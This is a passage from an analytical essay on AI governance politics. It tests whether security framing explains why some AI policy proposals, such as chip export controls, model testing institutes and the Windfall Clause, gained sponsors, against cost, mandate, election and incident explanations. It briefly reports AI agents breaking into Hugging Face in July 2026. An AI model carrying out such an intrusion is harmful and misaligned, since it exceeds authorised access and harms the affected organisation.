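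If Chinese developers are about six months behind, one of Amodei's waiting periods would use up only part of that lead. Two waits of 90 days, or three of 60, would use up all of it unless Chinese developers also slowed down. A longer slowdown would therefore need either a bigger lead, which means more of the controls that Beijing resents, or an agreement with Beijing that both sides could check.

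## Which explanation fits the cases

Amodei's plan to slow AI development will need more than a persuasive framing to become law. Congress would have to vote for it, and the leading companies would lose time. Obstacles like these, rather than the security filter, could explain why some AI proposals found sponsors and others didn't, whatever language their authors used.

### Eight cases compared

The table lists the framing used when the first sponsor made a commitment, because the language often changed later. The date is when the case first reached its highest level.

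| Case | Framing at the outset | Sponsor | Highest level | Date | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Risk-based: accidents and arms races | Open Philanthropy | 1 | January 2019 | Donors |
| Windfall Clause | Fairness and the common good | Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and others, for research | 1 | By 2020 | AI companies |
| Chip export controls | Threat-based: China's military | Commerce Department and White House | 3 | October 2022 | Chipmakers |
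| Public input into AI | Legitimacy | Anthropic and OpenAI; Taiwan's digital ministry | 1; 2 in Taiwan | 2023; 2024 in Taiwan | AI companies, in control more than money |
| UK institute | Risk-based: broad safety, including security | UK technology department | 2 | November 2023 | Taxpayers |
| US model testing | Risk-based: broad safety, including security | Commerce Department; later also the NSA and Treasury | 2 | November 2023 | Taxpayers, and developers that delay a release |
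| Concentration of power | Structural in one paper, threat-based in another | Future of Life Institute, Longview and others | 1 | From 2024 | Donors now; later, the governments and companies that accept limits |
| European product rules | Product safety and fundamental rights | EU institutions | 3 | August 2024 | Companies that develop and sell AI |

Apart from Taiwan's assembly, four cases reached level 2 or 3, and only the chip controls began with a named adversary. All four were presented as ways to prevent some kind of harm, whereas the Windfall Clause and the experiments in public input would have moved money or authority away from AI companies. But presenting a proposal as a way to prevent harm isn't enough, because research on concentrated power is presented that way too and has only philanthropic money.

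Classifying the British and American testing bodies by their current language would make three of the four cases security cases. With so few cases, the choice of date is enough to change the result.

### Security framing on its own

If the security filter works, a proposal with a security argument should do better than a similar proposal without one. The chip controls fit this prediction, but the AI Act and California's chatbot law became binding without a security argument. The Manhattan Project-style program and chip tracking have not become law despite having one. CAISI described its work in security terms and still lost influence.

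Two plans from July 2025 look like a natural comparison. The White House's AI Action Plan presents AI as a race for global dominance. A year later, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found progress on more than half of the plan's 103 recommendations. Days before the White House plan came out, more than 90 labor, consumer and civil society groups had launched a rival People's AI Action Plan, according to the AI Now Institute, which helped lead the effort. The rival plan had many supporters but no body with the power to carry it out. Amba Kak, the institute's co-director, predicted that "But what about China?" would be the answer whenever the groups asked about jobs, water or children.

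However, the different fates of the two plans are weak evidence about the effect of framing. The White House wrote the first plan itself, so the plan had a sponsor before any of its text about China was written. The rival plan came from outside the government and opposed its policy, so it would probably have failed however it was framed.

### Who would pay, and who can act

The economist George Stigler argued that regulation often serves the companies it regulates. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his argument that a company with a large stake in a rule has more reason to influence it than consumers who each have a small one. Suppose a tax took $10 billion from each of five AI companies and divided the money among 340 million Americans. Each person would gain about $147, which wouldn't pay for a day of lobbying, while each company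 could spend $100 million to defeat the tax and still save $9.9 billion.

On this account, proposals that charge a few large companies should stall or shrink, and proposals that donors or taxpayers finance should do better. Most of the cases in the table fit this pattern. The Windfall Clause has no signatories, model testing in Britain and the United States is still voluntary, and Nvidia's trade association has opposed chip tracking. When Trump postponed his order on model testing, reportedly after technology executives objected, he told reporters "I didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Lobbying spending is also consistent with this explanation. In its 2025 count, relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Issue One found that eight large technology companies had spent $36 million. Nvidia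 had spent 388% more than by the same point a year earlier, and that summer the administration allowed it to sell H20 chips to China.

The chip controls are also the main exception. Nvidia expected restrictions imposed in 2025 to cut its sales by $8 billion in a single quarter, according to a report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Few proposals have cost one company so much, yet the government adopted the controls, though it later relaxed them. A security argument may therefore matter most when a powerful company stands to lose. Company opposition can't explain why the British institute dropped bias from its work, since testing for bias would have cost companies little more than the tests it kept.

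A related explanation is that proposals fail when no existing body has the job of carrying them out. The US government could restrict chips under an export control law, and the European Commission could regulate AI as a product, but no institution collects a share of company profits for the whole of humanity. The Action Plan contains some evidence for this explanation. It recommended an AI research hub in the Department of Labor and asked the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study AI's effects on work, which the Partnership on AI noted with approval. Although the plan was about winning a race, it could address a domestic economic question because existing departments already gathered statistics on workers, a task much easier to assign than paying them.

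Mandates can't be the whole explanation, because governments sometimes create a body when they want one, as Britain did with its AI safety institute in 2023 and the United States did within days. Congress also has the power to tax AI companies but hasn't used it. A missing mandate delays a proposal and makes it harder to adopt, but it may also be a sign that nobody with power wants the proposal.

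### Funders' beliefs, elections and alarming events

Philanthropic funders make grants that fit what they already think. Open Philanthropy already agreed with Danzig about the dangers of chasing technological superiority when it paid for CSET, and it also funded outreach for his report. Longview chose concentrated power as a subject before inviting applications. In such cases the funder's beliefs can explain both the grant and the framing, so the framing may have had no separate effect on the funding.

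Funders' beliefs explain only level 1. They can sustain work on an idea, but they don't decide whether a government adopts it. Open Philanthropy helped fund both the Windfall Clause, which went no further than level 1, and CSET, whose researchers developed a case for chip controls.

Elections seem to change the names, strictness and people in charge of AI programs more than whether the programs exist. This only partly fits the prediction that changes of government produce sudden shifts in sponsorship, with new leaders dropping what their predecessors supported. Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI, and his officials removed "safety" from the American institute's name, but much of the work continued. The Congressional Research Service observes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in the order he rescinded. Chip controls have lasted through two administrations, and Britain's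 institute has worked under three prime ministers.

Divisions within a government can matter as much as a change of government. The law firm A&O Shearman describes national security and anti-regulation factions inside the Trump administration. The June order gave the national security faction classified tests and the anti-regulation faction voluntary access.

Alarming incidents explain the timing of several decisions that elections don't explain. Grok's nude images came before the European ban on nudification apps, and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos came before the June order. But no single shocking event led to the CSET grant or the first chip controls, and no new federal law had followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents as of early December. Thomas Birkland's research on such events helps explain the difference. According to Signé's *From Agenda Setting to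 Policy Adoption* (2026), he found that an event is more likely to lead to action if the public already cares about the subject, the cause and harm are clear, and organized groups are ready to use it. The nudification scandal met all three conditions. Gradual disempowerment would have trouble meeting any of them, since it has no single event at its center.

### Measurement and merit

Officials may prefer proposals they can define with a number. The first chip rule had a performance threshold of 4,800, and the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training calculations. A legislator who wants to limit "loss of influence" has no comparable number to put in a bill.

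Ease of measurement helps officials write a rule they already want, but it does little to make them want one. The Windfall Clause was one of the most precisely quantified proposals in AI governance, with a rate for every band of profit, and no one signed it. Researchers had a standard test for social bias, with nine categories, but the British institute still dropped the subject. It put far more money into alignment, which has no agreed measure of success.

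Sponsors may also have simply chosen the better proposals. The Windfall Clause had real problems with enforcement, and a government that learns a model can break into banks has good reason to test it. This explanation is difficult to assess because people who disagree about AI policy also disagree about which proposals are good. They even dispute whether the chip controls achieve their aims. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls had held back innovation at the companies they affected. It also notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a strong model with the weaker chips it could still buy.

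Public opinion is one rough measure of merit. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint survey experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between policy packages with different features, which let researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. They generally preferred safety to innovation, public oversight to self-regulation by companies, and international to national rules. The European AI Act fits those preferences fairly well, but American testing, which is national and voluntary, doesn't. Popularity therefore can't explain the pattern, though people who prefer public oversight don't necessarily support a windfall payment.

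Officials also have to hear what the public wants. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied with how each government asked. Its subtitle includes the charge that policymakers "are not really listening". Signé describes a study by Daniel Schiff in which public attention to AI on social media influenced the attention of members of Congress when the discussion was about economics, but not when it was about ethics. This might help explain why profit sharing has reached Congress as a bill while public votes on AI models have not.

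### How several causes can act together

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a way to combine these explanations in 1984. He had studied how issues reach the agenda of the US federal government, and concluded that three largely separate processes, which he called streams, have to meet. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe them roughly as follows:

- **Problems.** Officials can attend to only a few of the many things that go wrong, and their attention moves quickly.
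- **Policies.** Researchers, officials and advocates develop solutions slowly, often before anyone in power is interested. An idea is more likely to survive if it is workable, affordable, compatible with the values of people in the field, and acceptable to the public and politicians.
- **Politics.** Leaders need a motive and an opportunity to act, which may come from an election, a change in the national mood or pressure from interest groups.

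When all three meet, a "window of opportunity" opens, usually briefly. People Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs keep their favorite solutions ready and attach them to whatever problem is getting attention.

Security framing and alarming incidents mostly affect the first stream. Measurement, cost, merit and the beliefs of research funders affect the second. Elections and opposition from companies belong to the third. In the chip case, the problem was rivalry with China, CSET and others had worked out a solution, and the Biden administration had the motive and legal power to use it. The Windfall Clause addressed a problem that didn't yet exist, its enforcement was uncertain, and politicians had little to gain from a company's promise to share its profits with humanity.

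A simple model shows why the same framing could help one proposal far more than another. Kingdon's account is not mathematical, but suppose a proposal succeeds only if officials notice the problem, a workable solution exists and the politics are favorable. If these conditions are independent, the chance of success is the product of their probabilities.

| | Officials notice | Workable solution | Favorable politics | Chance of success |
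|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A, ordinary framing | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Proposal A, security framing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 65% |
| Proposal B, ordinary framing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Proposal B, security framing | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 11% |

Security framing has the same effect on attention in both cases, but it raises the first proposal's chance of gaining a sponsor by about 29 percentage points and the second's by only about 5. A researcher who studied only proposals like the first would think framing is very powerful. In practice, the conditions aren't independent, since a frightening threat may also make the politics more favorable.

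Later researchers divided Kingdon's window in two. In the version by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, which Signé summarizes, a proposal first reaches the agenda when a problem is matched with a solution. Whether it becomes policy is settled in a second window, where the outcome depends heavily on who can block it. Chip tracking and Slotkin's limits on military AI have both reached the agenda but have not yet been adopted. Security framing seems to help more with getting a proposal onto the agenda than with getting it adopted.

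If advocates routinely look for problems to attach their solutions to, as Kingdon argues, then translation, such as recasting a chip-monitoring scheme as a defense against smuggling, is ordinary political behavior, and security is one of many problems they could choose. During a recession, the same advocates might talk about jobs.

The weakness of this account is that almost any success can look, in hindsight, like three streams meeting. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether researchers can define the parts precisely enough to measure their effects. Predicting outcomes would be a fairer test. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, bills on model testing and child safety will have text and sponsors ready, while campaigners worried about layoffs still lack a simple measure. If Kingdon is right, those bills should do better than measures on layoffs, even if voters care more about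 jobs.

### What the language of official texts can show

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer the most direct measurements of how American institutions talk about AI. They studied 25 texts, which they call speech acts, from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They marked passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and compared how often each code appeared. The frequencies differed most between a 2019 text by the National Security Commission on AI and President Biden's 2023 executive order.

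| Share of all codings in the document | National Security Commission on AI | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's text also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language, so a body set up to study national security will tend to describe threats, and a White House directing many civilian agencies will tend to describe risks. That seems likely, but the two texts also had different subjects and appeared under different presidents, and these differences could produce the same numbers. A 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service had a much higher share for "militarization", at 43.7%, even though the service has no military mission. The report was about AI and national security, so the topic may matter as much as the institution.

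The coding doesn't show that security language wins sponsors. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did not set out to test that, and their government texts came from bodies that already had official backing. A test would also need failed proposals and a record of each proposal's outcome. In this pair, the less militarized text had more immediate force. The commission could only advise, whereas Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that such requirements are normal in aviation and medicine.

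Yet Biden's order, though written in the language of risk, took its power to demand those reports from the Defense Production Act, a national security law. This is another sign that existing powers can matter more than how a document describes a danger, and counting words would miss it.

### When policy becomes a matter of survival

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a stronger claim about the power of language. An ordinary policy question has several legitimate answers, and people can bargain over them. Abiri argues that once officials equate leadership in AI with national survival, only two answers remain, and leniency toward companies looks like the patriotic one. The country then makes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", giving up safety rules to win first and deal with the consequences later.

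This bargain makes sense only if a temporary burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies enough to matter, and being first adds more to security than hastily built systems take away. Abiri disputes all three claims. He also finds a milder version of the bargain in China, where regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing of generative AI in 2023 but kept strict controls on content.

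This is almost the opposite of the security filter, because here security language defeats proposals for regulation. Invoking China could win a sponsor for an export control but lose one for a safety test, which may be why counts of security language predict so little.

Abiri has good evidence that companies use such language. In their submissions on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google asked for a national framework "focused on protecting national security". Both wanted federal law to override state rules on AI. The practice predates the Trump administration's second term. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

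His evidence that security language works is weaker. He calls the security argument against regulation "nearly irresistible", but in 2025 its supporters used it to promote a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. CSET researchers had also invoked national security to oppose the ban.

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied all 10,068 submissions. They read 45 closely and used a language model to classify every submission by type of author and outlook. They set aside 485 as off-topic or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from everyone else. Industry mostly wrote about American leadership, security and innovation. Civil society groups more often wrote about rights and accountability, and Carvão and colleagues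 conclude that these groups rejected national security as the main way to think about AI.

The automatic labels make it hard to separate security arguments from commercial ones. The researchers told the model to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition, so a company that wanted more power lines to compete with China could count as a hawk. However, the two kinds of argument may be just as mixed in the submissions themselves.

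The close reading raises a more serious problem for Abiri. Companies and their critics both appeal to national security, so that appeal can't explain which of them gets what it wants. Anthropic used national security to ask for more regulation, arguing that the government should require developers to test their models if there was evidence of critical risks. Meta said that restricting open models would help China, while Anthropic wanted export limits on some model weights to avoid helping China. A democracy research group at Harvard warned that AI's power to manipulate voters could threaten "free societies and national security". According to Just Security, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also cited competition with China in support of open models.

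### Selection, reverse causation and later reframing

The eight cases overrepresent ideas that found sponsors, because they are well documented partly as a result of being sponsored. An idea dropped after one meeting with a foundation left little to study. CSET, its paper on chip controls and the Windfall Clause also had a funder and a researcher in common, so the cases provide fewer than eight independent tests. Most come from the United States and Britain, where security agencies are unusually strong, which probably makes the filter look more general than it is.

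Sponsors can also prompt the security language in proposals. In January 2025 Trump ordered a plan to sustain America's "global AI dominance", and the government then asked for comments. Google's reply quoted that goal and welcomed it. Months later, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) included a statement from Anthropic that many of the plan's recommendations reflected Anthropic's submission. Anthropic may have persuaded the administration or asked for things the administration already wanted, and the order of events fits both explanations.

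Kingdon's account suggests a less obvious kind of reverse causation. Cairney and Zahariadis note that attention to a problem may grow and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. American officials may have talked more about China's use of chips because export controls gave them a way to respond. If so, the available legal power led to some of the security language that was later credited with producing the rule.

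Sometimes the sponsor adds the new framing, as Britain's institute did with its alignment research and Longview did with research on unemployment. This reframing may protect or enlarge a budget and may change what the research covers, but it can't have won the original sponsor. The chip controls are the only one of the four cases that reached level 2 or 3 in which a threat-based argument came early enough that it could have caused the first commitment. Even in that case, American officials were pressing the Dutch government to restrict chipmaking machines a year before CSET published its paper.
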